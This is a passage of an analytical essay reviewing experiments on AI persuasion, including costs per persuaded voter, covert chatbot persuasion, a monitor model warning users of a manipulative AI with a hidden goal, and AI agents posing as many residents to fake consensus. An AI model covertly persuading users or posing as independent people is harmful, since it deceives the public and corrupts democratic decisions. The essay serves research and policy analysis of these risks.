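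These numbers measure how many people end up supporting the policy, so they are not comparable with the average shifts in opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The result for a second issue, the minimum wage, was similar but rests on a weaker comparison, because a technical fault blanked out the human video and Chen and colleagues used an adjusted estimate from an earlier experiment instead.

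The advertisement was also at a disadvantage because it lasted a minute at most, while the median conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the model. But a campaign can show an advertisement to people who would never agree to a chat.

Chen and colleagues attribute the models' lead to recent gains in general ability, but their two rounds support this only modestly. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 had an effect of 15.9 points in August, and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, had an effect of 16.7 points in November. The rounds are not strictly comparable, because in November every chatbot argued against the participant's existing view.

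Until recently, AI had no clear lead over human persuaders. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The models studied ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7.

Newer models are more persuasive than people, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, describes four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The three experiments on attitudes used ten British policy questions. AI beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6.

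The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then returned for about eight more hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. AI still beat them by 4.1 points after this practice.

AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Without those limits, AI began replying almost at once and wrote 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

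AI's advantage over a skilled human therefore seems to come from how much it can say in one conversation. A resident with one good assistant has the same advantage, and running thousands of agents does not increase it within a single conversation. The researchers also say that cheap, widely available persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with better-funded rivals, although it could also strengthen those who already spend most.

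### Whether facts persuade, and whether they are true

If volume matters, a model should persuade better when it gives more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight instructions on how to argue, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect 27% larger than that of a plain instruction to be persuasive. In the comparison with human experts, differences in the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders.

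Chen and colleagues tested the same instruction to use facts and found no overall benefit. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also had a model rate the tactics used in 4,790 conversations. Citing sources and numbers had no clear relation to how much people changed their views, while suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a representative, was associated with much larger shifts. Without the instruction, GPT-5 suggested such actions unusually often, so telling it to use facts may have displaced a more effective tactic.

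These ratings show only correlations, and the experiments covered two American issues rather than 707 British ones. The test with the slowed-down AI is stronger evidence that volume matters, because the researchers controlled how fast and how much the AI wrote. But the change affected length, speed and content together, so the test can't isolate the effect of the facts. A campaign would do best to test its instructions on the model it plans to use.

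Greater persuasiveness also tended to come with lower accuracy. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 81% of the models' claims were mostly accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, this fell to 62% when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

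*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether the listener thought the persuader had lied. This counts against the idea, built into Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, that the side with the better case gets more influence for each dollar, because a true case has that advantage only if the audience can recognise that it is true.

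### How long the effect lasts

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month after the conversation. Persuasion about candidates fades at a similar rate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on experiments by Lin and colleagues, reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month. Some voters can also be harder to persuade in the first place. According to AEI, an American think tank, a chatbot in Lin and colleagues' experiments moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, compared with about 10 points in Canadian and Polish elections.

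Much less of the persuasive effect remains after several months. In the study that compared AI with human experts, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when participants were contacted again after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

A principal trying to influence a decision with a fixed date can hold its conversations just before that date. One that wants a shift in opinion to last must keep paying for new conversations, which favours the side with more money. These experiments have not yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations with the same person add up.

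### From opinions to signatures

Officials respond to what people do as well as to what they think. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, tree protection and child poverty. Participants counted as signatories only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, a conversation with a persuasive model raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

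Across 15 combinations of model and instruction, the effect on opinions had practically no correlation with the effect on signatures. In the second experiment, arguing with facts about the issue was the weakest of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points.

An exploratory analysis suggests this happened because AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and mobilised mainly existing supporters to sign it.

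That distinction makes the number of people on each side matter again. Suppose one conversation gets one in five existing supporters to sign when they otherwise would not have. If the delivery ban has 100,000 supporters, agents working for it could add 20,000 signatures. If the company has 500 local sympathisers, its agents could add 100, and to get more they would first have to change some minds.

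AI can also raise money. In the last experiment with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and canvassers with experience raising money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### Models that argue the side they are given

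These findings would matter little if models refused to argue for a view they were assigned. In the August experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation. In November, the only refusal came from Claude, which set out both sides of the question instead.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive of the four models in the November experiment, although it scored 94% on Anthropic's own test of even-handedness. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic instructs Claude to refrain from persuasive rhetoric and has trained it to avoid swaying users on high-stakes political questions. A model that is even-handed by default can still argue hard for a side it is assigned.

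Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues told the models to persuade people without revealing that they were trying to. The size of the effects implies that the models mostly complied, so refusals did little to limit what a principal could have them argue in these experiments.

### Paid listeners and a single speaker

Participants in these experiments are paid, and many stay in the conversation much longer than required. Outside a survey, the company's agents would have to interest residents who could close the window at once. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the UK were less willing to join a conversation when its purpose was to persuade them. The difference in the United States was in the same direction but not quite statistically significant. In both countries, people saw persuasive outreach as less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom.

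Survey experiments could also understate how persuasive AI is, because people may trust a familiar chatbot that remembers them more than one they meet in a survey. Velez (2026) raises both possibilities in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, whose title gives the result of a field experiment designed with them in mind.

The standard design also has only one side speaking. In a real dispute, a resident might hear from the company's agent and then ask her own assistant. The closest experiments to this come from research on how people can supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have. In these experiments, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a factual question, and a person decides which is right.

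In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of the scientific consensus on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. The share of correct answers rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when AI advocates argued both sides. It fell from 61.4% to 60.0% when there was a single AI advocate that argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

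That small overall change combines large movements in both directions. When a lone advocate argued against a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge ended with it in only 49% of sessions. When a lone advocate argued for the right answer to a judge who had started with a wrong one, the judge switched in 75% of sessions.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model and questions about little-known scientific developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when both sides had an advocate, but did not improve when only one did.

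In these debates, both sides had the same model and the same number of turns, and under this parity people tended to move towards the truth. The result might be different if one side could afford a better advocate, or could reach the listener ten times before the other side spoke. A dispute over night deliveries also has no agreed correct answer to check against, so an experiment on it would have to measure how far the two advocates' effects cancelled out.

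An AI model can also help listeners by warning them of manipulation, without arguing the opposing side. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had a second model watch conversations in which an AI system with a hidden goal tried to steer 120 people's decisions on matters such as hiring and investment. The second model privately warned people when it detected manipulation, and the share of successful attempts fell from 65.4% to 30.4%, even though the second model was weaker than the one it watched. It also raised some false alarms, which made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the appropriate decision when the AI system was honest.

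## Field experiments and the cost of reaching people

In survey experiments, researchers pay people to hear an argument out. A campaign has to find its own listeners. The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion in 1992 as two steps: a person first has to receive a message, and only then can accept or reject it. Survey experiments measure acceptance. Receiving the message has a price of its own, the exposure cost, which is what it costs to get a person to see a message or enter a conversation. For any campaign,

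people persuaded = people approached × share who receive the message × effect on those who receive it.

A better model raises the last term but barely changes the middle one, because people decide whether to start a conversation before they know how well the model argues.

### The price of one persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of both steps. They first ran a survey experiment on 5,198 people, in which a chatbot and a video of a teacher each argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points a month later. The researchers then tried to find people outside the survey who would talk to the chatbot.

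The first attempt was an advertisement on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. It cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message, or $3.63 each. Running the model added about five cents per conversation, bringing the total to $3.68. If one conversation in twenty produces a lasting supporter, each supporter costs $74. A second advertisement offered people $1 to take part, and the third method used Prolific, a website whose members answer surveys for money.

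| Way of finding people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

For comparison, they estimated that a video advertisement costs $100 per persuaded voter. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives almost the same figures, taken from the version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Both use the word "voter" loosely, since the survey asked about a policy and did not involve casting a vote.

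Computing made up 1.4% of the cost of a conversation in the first Meta campaign and 1.9% in the second. The rest was spent on getting people to talk. If the model had been free to run, the cost per persuaded voter in the first campaign would have fallen from $74 to $73.

### Running out of listeners

The Meta advertisement that offered $1 reached 8,253 people. Of these, 102 typed something to the chatbot and 73, fewer than one in a hundred, typed at least twice. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations of that length and 57,000 votes, and would cost roughly $4 million at the prices they paid. They suspect the true number would be lower, because a university ran the advertisement and people tend to respond better to universities than to other senders. Prolific is cheaper per conversation, but it has only about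 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes.

The same limit would stop the logistics company much sooner. Suppose its town has 200,000 adults and all of them see an advertisement offering a dollar for a chat about night deliveries. At the Meta response rate, about 1,800 would have a real conversation and about 90 would change sides. This would cost around $6,500, so the company could not spend nearly all of its $2 million this way. More people would presumably talk if it offered more than a dollar, but the researchers tested no higher offer on Meta.

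Video advertisements don't run out of people to reach as quickly. Google estimated that a month of unskippable YouTube advertisements would reach 42 million people. Their main attraction is that viewers don't have to agree to anything.

### How much of the effect survives outside a survey

The comparison between $74 and $100 depends heavily on how much of the video's survey effect would remain in real use. People in a survey have to watch the video and are told to pay attention, whereas people on YouTube are waiting for something else. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate how much would remain. The estimates ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%, and Chen and colleagues used 1%.

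At 1%, a lasting effect of 5 points shrinks to 0.05 points, so it takes 2,000 views to gain one supporter. They priced views at $50 per thousand, which gives $100. With those inputs the formula reduces to

cost per persuaded voter = $1 ÷ fraction of the survey effect that survives.

If 14% of the effect survives, as the median expert estimated, the advertisement's cost is about $7, far below that of any version of the chatbot. The advertisement would still cost less than every version if slightly more than 2% of the effect survived.

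The cost per persuaded voter also depends on the price of an ad view. Google's figures range from $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, while the $50 figure came from practitioners who had bought advertising in the 2024 election. At Google's prices, even an advertisement that keeps 1% of its effect costs between $5 and $16 per persuaded voter.

There was reason to choose the lowest answer. Experts tend to overestimate persuasion, and a 2018 review of 49 field experiments by Joshua Kalla, one of the researchers, and David Broockman had found that campaign contact in American general elections had minimal effects. But the $74 estimate for the chatbot includes no such discount. It assumes that a stranger who answers a Meta advertisement with a single message changes their view as much as a paid participant, although the median participant in the survey took four turns. Chen and colleagues acknowledge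 this problem and say that the people they found through Prolific engaged more than those they found through Meta.

If conversations also kept only 14% of their survey effect, a persuaded voter would cost between about $340 and $530. Conversations probably keep more of their effect than advertisements do, since somebody who types a reply has at least read the message. For the chatbot to be cheaper, though, the share a conversation keeps would have to be about 50 to 75 times as large as the share an advertisement keeps, which is possible if advertisements keep 1% but not if they keep 14%.

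Stronger models would lower the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter, but on these figures it would still be higher than an advertisement's. The estimate used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about as persuasive as the video. In the later benchmark by Chen and colleagues, models released in 2025 had 1.5 times the effect of a campaign advertisement on immigration and, in a weaker comparison, 2.3 times the effect on the minimum wage. If that advantage lasted, the lower ratio would reduce the chatbot's cost to $32 to $49 per persuaded voter, and the higher ratio would reduce it to $21 to $32. To match an advertisement's $7 per persuaded voter at the original prices, a conversation would need a lasting effect of 33 to 52 points instead of 5. A cheaper way of starting conversations would reduce the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter far more than any plausible improvement in its arguments.

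### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The cheapest way to start a conversation with people is to own the assistant they already use. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. A company that wanted to influence its users could do this more subtly.

Velez and two colleagues tested the tactful version in the summer of 2026. They built a full-featured chatbot on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to use it. They offered payment, but only 4,423 people enrolled, about one in 1,100.

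Participants used the chatbot for four weeks to get to know it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for eight more weeks. The first group had an ordinary chatbot. The second had one secretly instructed to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everybody. It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. The third group also had an ordinary chatbot, but at the end each person had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in survey experiments.

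| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Median number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero on the full scale and indistinguishable from zero on the single question about $1,500 a month.

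This is partly because the subject seldom came up. The researchers had chosen basic income because it touches on jobs, money and automation, and they expected nearly everyone to see the argument at least once. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had. The researchers then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. This helped, but 40% of the group still never saw basic income mentioned, and it appeared in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Election campaigns would have even fewer chances to make their case, since only 0.7% of all conversations on the platform during those eight weeks were about the elections, with the midterms approaching.

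The scarcity of persuasive conversations does not fully explain the small effect. Even among people whose chatbot argued its case at least once, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Users whose earlier chats suggested they would offer many openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those likely to offer few, but their views shifted no more. A passing remark in a conversation about a household budget seems to persuade people much less than nine minutes of argument.

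The hidden instruction could shift users' opinions when they discussed the subject it covered. In a pilot during the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to favour it. These conversations moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

Covert persuasion also made users slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. They did not use it less during the experiment. Velez and colleagues think a company that pushed harder would get larger effects but be caught sooner, because outsiders can ask a chatbot the same questions at different times and compare the answers.

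Few people hold strong views on basic income, so a real attempt to change minds on a more heated issue would probably have a smaller effect. But a real attempt could also have a larger one, because the instruction was mild, participants knew they might meet persuasive information, and nobody had trained the models to persuade. If the one-point estimate is right, a company with ten million users could shift 100,000 people without buying advertising. Only whoever runs the assistants has that power, and the logistics company cannot get it by renting five thousand agents of its own.

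The experiment also suggests that the cost estimates for open persuasion may be too low. Before the launch, single conversations about basic income moved Prolific members by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. The registered voters moved by only 0.36. The two tests differed in other ways, and the voters had been answering questions about basic income every week, which may have settled their views. But if ordinary voters respond about half as strongly as paid survey takers, the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter doubles, to between about $100 and $150.

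### Whether people mind being approached by AI

Exposure would cost even more if people avoided campaigns that used AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* tested whether they would, with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each person named an issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side that was asking to talk. Some read that the campaigner was a human, and others that it was a chatbot.

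The chatbot made no measurable difference to people's willingness to take part, which differed by 0.02 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.03 in the United Kingdom. In the United Kingdom, people who usually avoid political conversations were comparatively favourable towards the chatbot, so agents might reach some people who would refuse to talk to a canvasser.

Respondents still rated the chatbot's approach about 0.6 points less acceptable in both countries, thought about half a point worse of the organisation behind it, and said they would be more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. A campaign that uses agents may therefore find it no harder to get a first conversation with someone, but harder to get a second. One principal's use of agents can also make people harder to reach for everybody else, including a residents' group that has never used an agent.

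These are reactions to a description, so they are a poor guide to how many people would talk to a chatbot. Average willingness was near the middle of the scale, but fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the paid Meta advertisement had a real exchange. Respondents also knew they were judging a machine. A campaign could try to hide that, but it would gain little persuasive power. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, a chatbot that called itself human persuaded people no better than one that said it was an AI.

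### Exposure that nobody buys

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the general argument that a message's impact is the number of people who see it multiplied by its average effect on each of them, and that audience size varies far more than persuasiveness. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. A widely seen message of average persuasiveness therefore usually has more impact than a highly persuasive one with a typical audience.

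The results above fit this well. The older and newer models differed by a factor of about two, while a Meta advertisement reached more than a hundred times as many people as stayed to talk.

Advertisements that reach more people may persuade each viewer less. Tucker (2012), in *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, used randomised tests of commercial video advertisements and found that those with more views did less to make people want the product. The qualities that lead people to share a video can also make it less persuasive. This weakens the argument but doesn't overturn it, since a video would have to lose nearly all its effect on each viewer to cancel out a hundredfold larger audience.

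Even if exposure is important, it also doesn't follow that money is, because people see a great deal of content that was passed on by a friend or posted by someone they already follow. Residents who want the delivery ban can talk to their neighbours at no charge. If 100,000 of them each have two conversations about it, those 200,000 conversations would cost about $740,000 at the price of the unpaid Meta campaign. This kind of exposure grows with the number of people who hold a view and are willing to mention it. The company can try to buy it, but would find it hard to hire large numbers of people to talk to their own friends.

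### What more campaign money buys

The best evidence on ordinary campaign spending comes from experiments that assign advertisements or visits at random. The 49 field experiments found minimal effects. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published 59 survey experiments on political advertisements, which had small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. Velez and colleagues point out that their covert chatbot moved people about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, about as much as a campaign advertisement changes a candidate's favourability.

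A small effect per person can still be good value when it costs five cents to show someone a message. At $7 to $100 per persuaded voter, closing a gap of 20,000 votes would cost between $140,000 and $2 million if the other side did nothing, but in most serious contests the other side campaigns too.

Advertising, like conversation, has a returns exponent of about 1 while there are new people to reach at a steady price. In a town of 200,000 adults, that stage ends at $10,000, which buys everybody one view of a video at $50 per thousand views. At 14% of the survey effect, one showing to everybody wins over about 1,400 people, or 0.7% of the town. With $2 million, the company could show it to everyone 200 times. If every showing worked as well as the first, support would shift by 140 percentage points, which is impossible, so returns must fall steeply somewhere between $10,000 and $2 million.

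It is hard to measure how steeply the returns from repeated messages diminish. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what a second exposure adds, using partisan news articles about legalising marijuana. They began with 7,393 people and surveyed them in three waves a week apart. In this and two later experiments, they found evidence that the effect of one short article or clip can last for up to a week, but they concluded that detecting any build-up from repeated exposure would take an unrealistic number of respondents. Earlier work that they review points to diminishing returns. One experiment found that a second exposure added to the effect, but by less than the first, and another found that repetition added nothing.

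Competition also raises the price of attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues note that advertising prices tend to rise as an election approaches because more campaigns want the same viewers. This may explain part of the gap between Google's $2.70 to $8.10 and the practitioners' $50. Some of a campaign's extra spending therefore raises prices for everyone without buying more attention, which hurts the side with the smaller budget most.

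Campaigns have also started to use AI in the advertisements themselves. The journalism organisation Poynter counted $187 million spent on promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and found that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). An earlier count in October found $137 million spent on 220 advertisements that AI had generated at least in part (Greenwood 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70% of the AI videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

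These totals measure what campaigns paid to show people the advertisements, not what they spent on AI or how many votes the advertisements won. The October figure averages about $620,000 of promotion per advertisement. Campaigns would probably have spent much of that money on conventional advertisements if AI had not been available.

### How much of a budget should go on computing

A campaign that pays several dollars for each listener has a reason to use a better model than the cheapest one. The right choice depends on the gain from training compute, which Hackenburg and colleagues measured at about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase, on top of an average of 9.4. Suppose again that a model's running cost rises in proportion to its training compute, and that finding a listener costs $3.63, as it did on Meta.

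Raising computing spending from five cents per conversation to 50 cents then increases the total cost by 12% and the effect by 17%, so it is worth doing. Going up to $5 is not, because it more than doubles the total cost and increases the effect by only a further 14%. The best choice is about 25 cents, or 7% of the budget, but it yields only about 6% more persuasion per dollar than the five-cent model.

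The share of the budget that should go to computing hardly depends on the price of a listener. It is about 9% if listeners cost five cents each and about 6% if they cost $36. A campaign should use a better model when listeners cost more, so the two costs rise together. With the smaller gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found among commercial models, 0.3 points for each tenfold increase, the share drops to between 1% and 2%.

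The figures come from British survey-takers and would differ for other audiences. Even so, computing would be the main expense of changing minds in conversation only if the figures were wrong by a large factor.

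## Many apparent speakers: experiments and detected account networks

A campaign pays for every person who sees its advertisements. An account that looks like an ordinary resident can join a local discussion for free, and readers may also take its comments as a sign of what the town thinks. If the logistics company had a thousand agents pose as a thousand residents, it would get some exposure without buying it, and the apparent agreement might persuade people who would ignore the same messages from a company account.

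Testing the second gain requires an experiment in which two groups of readers see the same messages the same number of times, and only the number of apparent speakers differs. An experiment that compares a thousand messages with one can't separate the effect of more apparent speakers from that of repetition.

### Why agreement persuades

Agreement among independent people is evidence. Suppose a councillor thinks there is a 50% chance that most of a neighbourhood wants night deliveries. Suppose also that a letter in favour is 1.5 times as likely to arrive if most people want them. One letter should raise her estimate to 60%. Ten letters written independently should raise it to 98%, because the factor of 1.5 applies ten times. But if one resident wrote all ten under different names, the other nine add no evidence, and her estimate should stay at 60%.

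People also agree with groups because they want to fit in. Psychologists call this normative influence, and distinguish it from informational influence, in which people treat others' opinions as evidence. Invented residents could exert both, provided that nobody realized they were fake.

### One voice or several

In their classic 1981 experiments on the number of speakers, the psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty played students arguments for a compulsory final-year exam. Three speakers who each gave a different argument were more persuasive than either one speaker who gave all three or three speakers who all gave the same one. Listeners seemed to pay fresh attention each time a new person spoke. Having more speakers helped only if the arguments were good, because closer attention made weak arguments less persuasive.

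In 1987 Harkins and Petty told some listeners that the speakers had worked together as a committee, and the advantage of having several speakers disappeared. Collins (2011) summarizes their findings as showing that multiple sources are particularly influential to the extent that people see them as diverse. A thousand agents making the same argument would therefore lose much of the advantage of posing as a thousand people. Language models make it cheap to give each persona a different argument.

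Later experiments found that one person can make an opinion seem more widely held just by repeating it. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007), 177 students read comments from a supposed focus group about preserving open land in New Jersey, then estimated what share of the state's homeowners supported the idea. The average estimate was 57% among students who read one comment from one homeowner, 66% among those who read three comments from that same homeowner, and 72% among those who read the same three comments from three homeowners.

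Most of the students could say how many people they had heard from, and the result was the same among those who could. Weaver and colleagues conclude that a repeated opinion feels familiar, and that people mistake this familiarity for popularity.

They also report that one person repeating an opinion was, on average, 90% as influential as three people. That figure appears to compare the final estimates, such as 66% for one person repeating the opinion and 72% for three people. The estimate after a single comment was 57%, so repetition raised it by 9 points and three people raised it by 15. By that measure, repetition had about 60% of the effect of three people.

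Knowing a group well only briefly kept people from mistaking one person's repeated opinion for a common one. Among Princeton students who already knew that the campus opposed professional schools, one student's repeated comments in favour did not change how common they thought support was until they had spent five minutes reading an unrelated science article. A councillor who knows her town may therefore discount a persistent letter-writer when the letters arrive but later remember the opinion as common.

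These students estimated what other people thought, and nobody measured whether their own opinions changed. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, measured readers' own confidence in a claim. In the first of five experiments, 240 people read invented news articles about Japan's economy. Everyone read one pessimistic article. One group also read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, another read four that all cited the same expert, and a comparison group read one optimistic article. Readers of four optimistic articles were more confident than the comparison group that the economy would improve, and it made almost no difference whether the articles cited four experts or one.

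The result was similar when the researchers replaced the journalists with students, who could not have checked the claims, and when readers had to identify the experts before giving their opinion. In another version, half the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources would be more believable. Even among these participants, the difference between groups was not statistically significant, but each group had only about 40 of them, which was too few to rule out a moderate difference.

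Readers did better at discounting repetition when the question was whether anyone had seen a bear on a school campus. Four articles that relied on one witness persuaded them hardly more than a single article did. If that pattern carries over to the delivery ban, someone running invented residents would gain little by having them all repeat one person's story of a lorry at 3 a.m., and would gain more by having them agree that the ban would harm local shops. The operator could also have each resident claim to have seen a different lorry.

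Pillai and Fazio, in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, used a setup closer to the way people read social media. They showed 229 people many true news headlines, each next to a photograph of the person who had supposedly shared it. Some headlines appeared three times with the same person, and others appeared three times with a different person each time. Repetition made headlines seem slightly truer, but the number of people sharing them made no difference. The result was the same in a further experiment, where each of the three people shared a differently worded version of the headline.

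Readers mostly lost track of who had shared what. On average, they thought 1.9 people had shared the headlines that came from one person, and 2.1 people had shared those that came from three.

| Experiment | Measure | Gain from one source, repeated | Gain from several sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and colleagues, open land | Estimated public support, in percentage points | 9 | 15 |
| Yousif and colleagues, Japan's economy | Confidence on a 100-point scale | 13 | 15 |
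| Yousif and colleagues, bear sighting | Confidence on a 100-point scale | 4 | 23 |
| Pillai and Fazio, shared headlines | Truth rating on a six-point scale | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The experiments measured these gains against a single message or, in Pillai and Fazio's case, against a headline that readers had not seen before. "One source" also means different things across the studies. Weaver's students and Pillai and Fazio's readers saw one person repeat something, while Yousif's readers saw four writers who relied on one expert. The company's invented residents would be like those four writers, except that readers could not see what they had in common.

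All these experiments used three or four supporting messages, but *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) used up to ten. Participants read mock social media posts in which news outlets reported expert support for genetically modified crops. Over the first few posts, confidence rose similarly whether the posts cited one expert or several. After that, it levelled off for people who kept seeing the same expert but kept rising for people who saw a new expert each time. A second experiment, with experts who opposed the crops, gave the same pattern.

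This fits other research that Connor Desai and colleagues review, in which repeating a claim adds little to its credibility after about five to ten exposures and can eventually make people suspicious. Posing as many people may therefore help a campaign only a little if it reaches each reader three times, but a good deal if it reaches them thirty times. Thirty exposures is already an extrapolation, and a thousand is a much larger one. Readers also differ. In one experiment that Connor Desai and colleagues describe, only 23% of participants consistently gave more weight to independent sources.

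### Several AI agents and one person

The company might not even need to pretend its agents are human. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents had cartoon faces, and participants knew they were talking to AI. Every group heard the same arguments in the same order, so only the number of speakers differed.

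When the agents disagreed with participants, three agents moved participants' opinions 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while a single agent with the same arguments moved them 0.16 points away from it. Participants who faced several agents also felt more pressure to agree, and some described wanting to belong to the group. This looks like normative influence, since several agents built on the same model are no better informed than one.

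Five agents were no more persuasive than three. Some participants in the five-agent group rejected the agents' arguments and moved further from the agents' position. When the agents agreed with the participant, five made the participant's opinion more extreme than three did, but not significantly more extreme than one did.

These results are fragile because each group had only about 30 people. The number of agents made a significant difference in three of the eight comparisons that Song and colleagues ran, and it had no effect on how far opinion moved on self-driving cars. The experiment is good evidence that several openly artificial speakers can sometimes put pressure on a person, but weak evidence of how much. The results for five agents give no reason to expect that fifty would have more influence.

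In another experiment, reported in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), one AI account with accurate views joined a small social network of people. Participants' beliefs became more accurate, and they tended to follow other people whose views were close to the AI's. The AI had this influence even though 51% of participants said afterwards that they had interacted with a bot, compared with 22% in the control group. A single agent can thus affect whom people listen to as well as what they hear.

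*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the proportion of agents in a group. The strength and content of the group's consensus changed with that proportion, as did people's sense that the consensus was their own, but none of these changes ran steadily in one direction. People also resisted contributions they thought were AI-generated, which affected whose conventions the group adopted. If real communities behave the same way, a principal could weaken its own side by adding agents to a discussion. But the experiment used a simple pattern of contacts, without the separate communities and opinion leaders of a real town.

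### The case for manufactured consensus

In *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues made the fullest argument that posing as many people will become more effective. The agents in what they call a malicious AI swarm would pose as distinct people, remember past exchanges, adapt to people's responses in real time, and work across several platforms with little human supervision. Older networks of automated accounts were easier to spot because they mostly copied and pasted.

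In their account, the swarm spreads the same message through many separate communities, in language suited to each, so that groups that normally disagree appear to agree. The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* (2026), a summary of the article, names this "synthetic consensus" as the main danger. This apparent agreement could influence people even if they doubted each individual claim.

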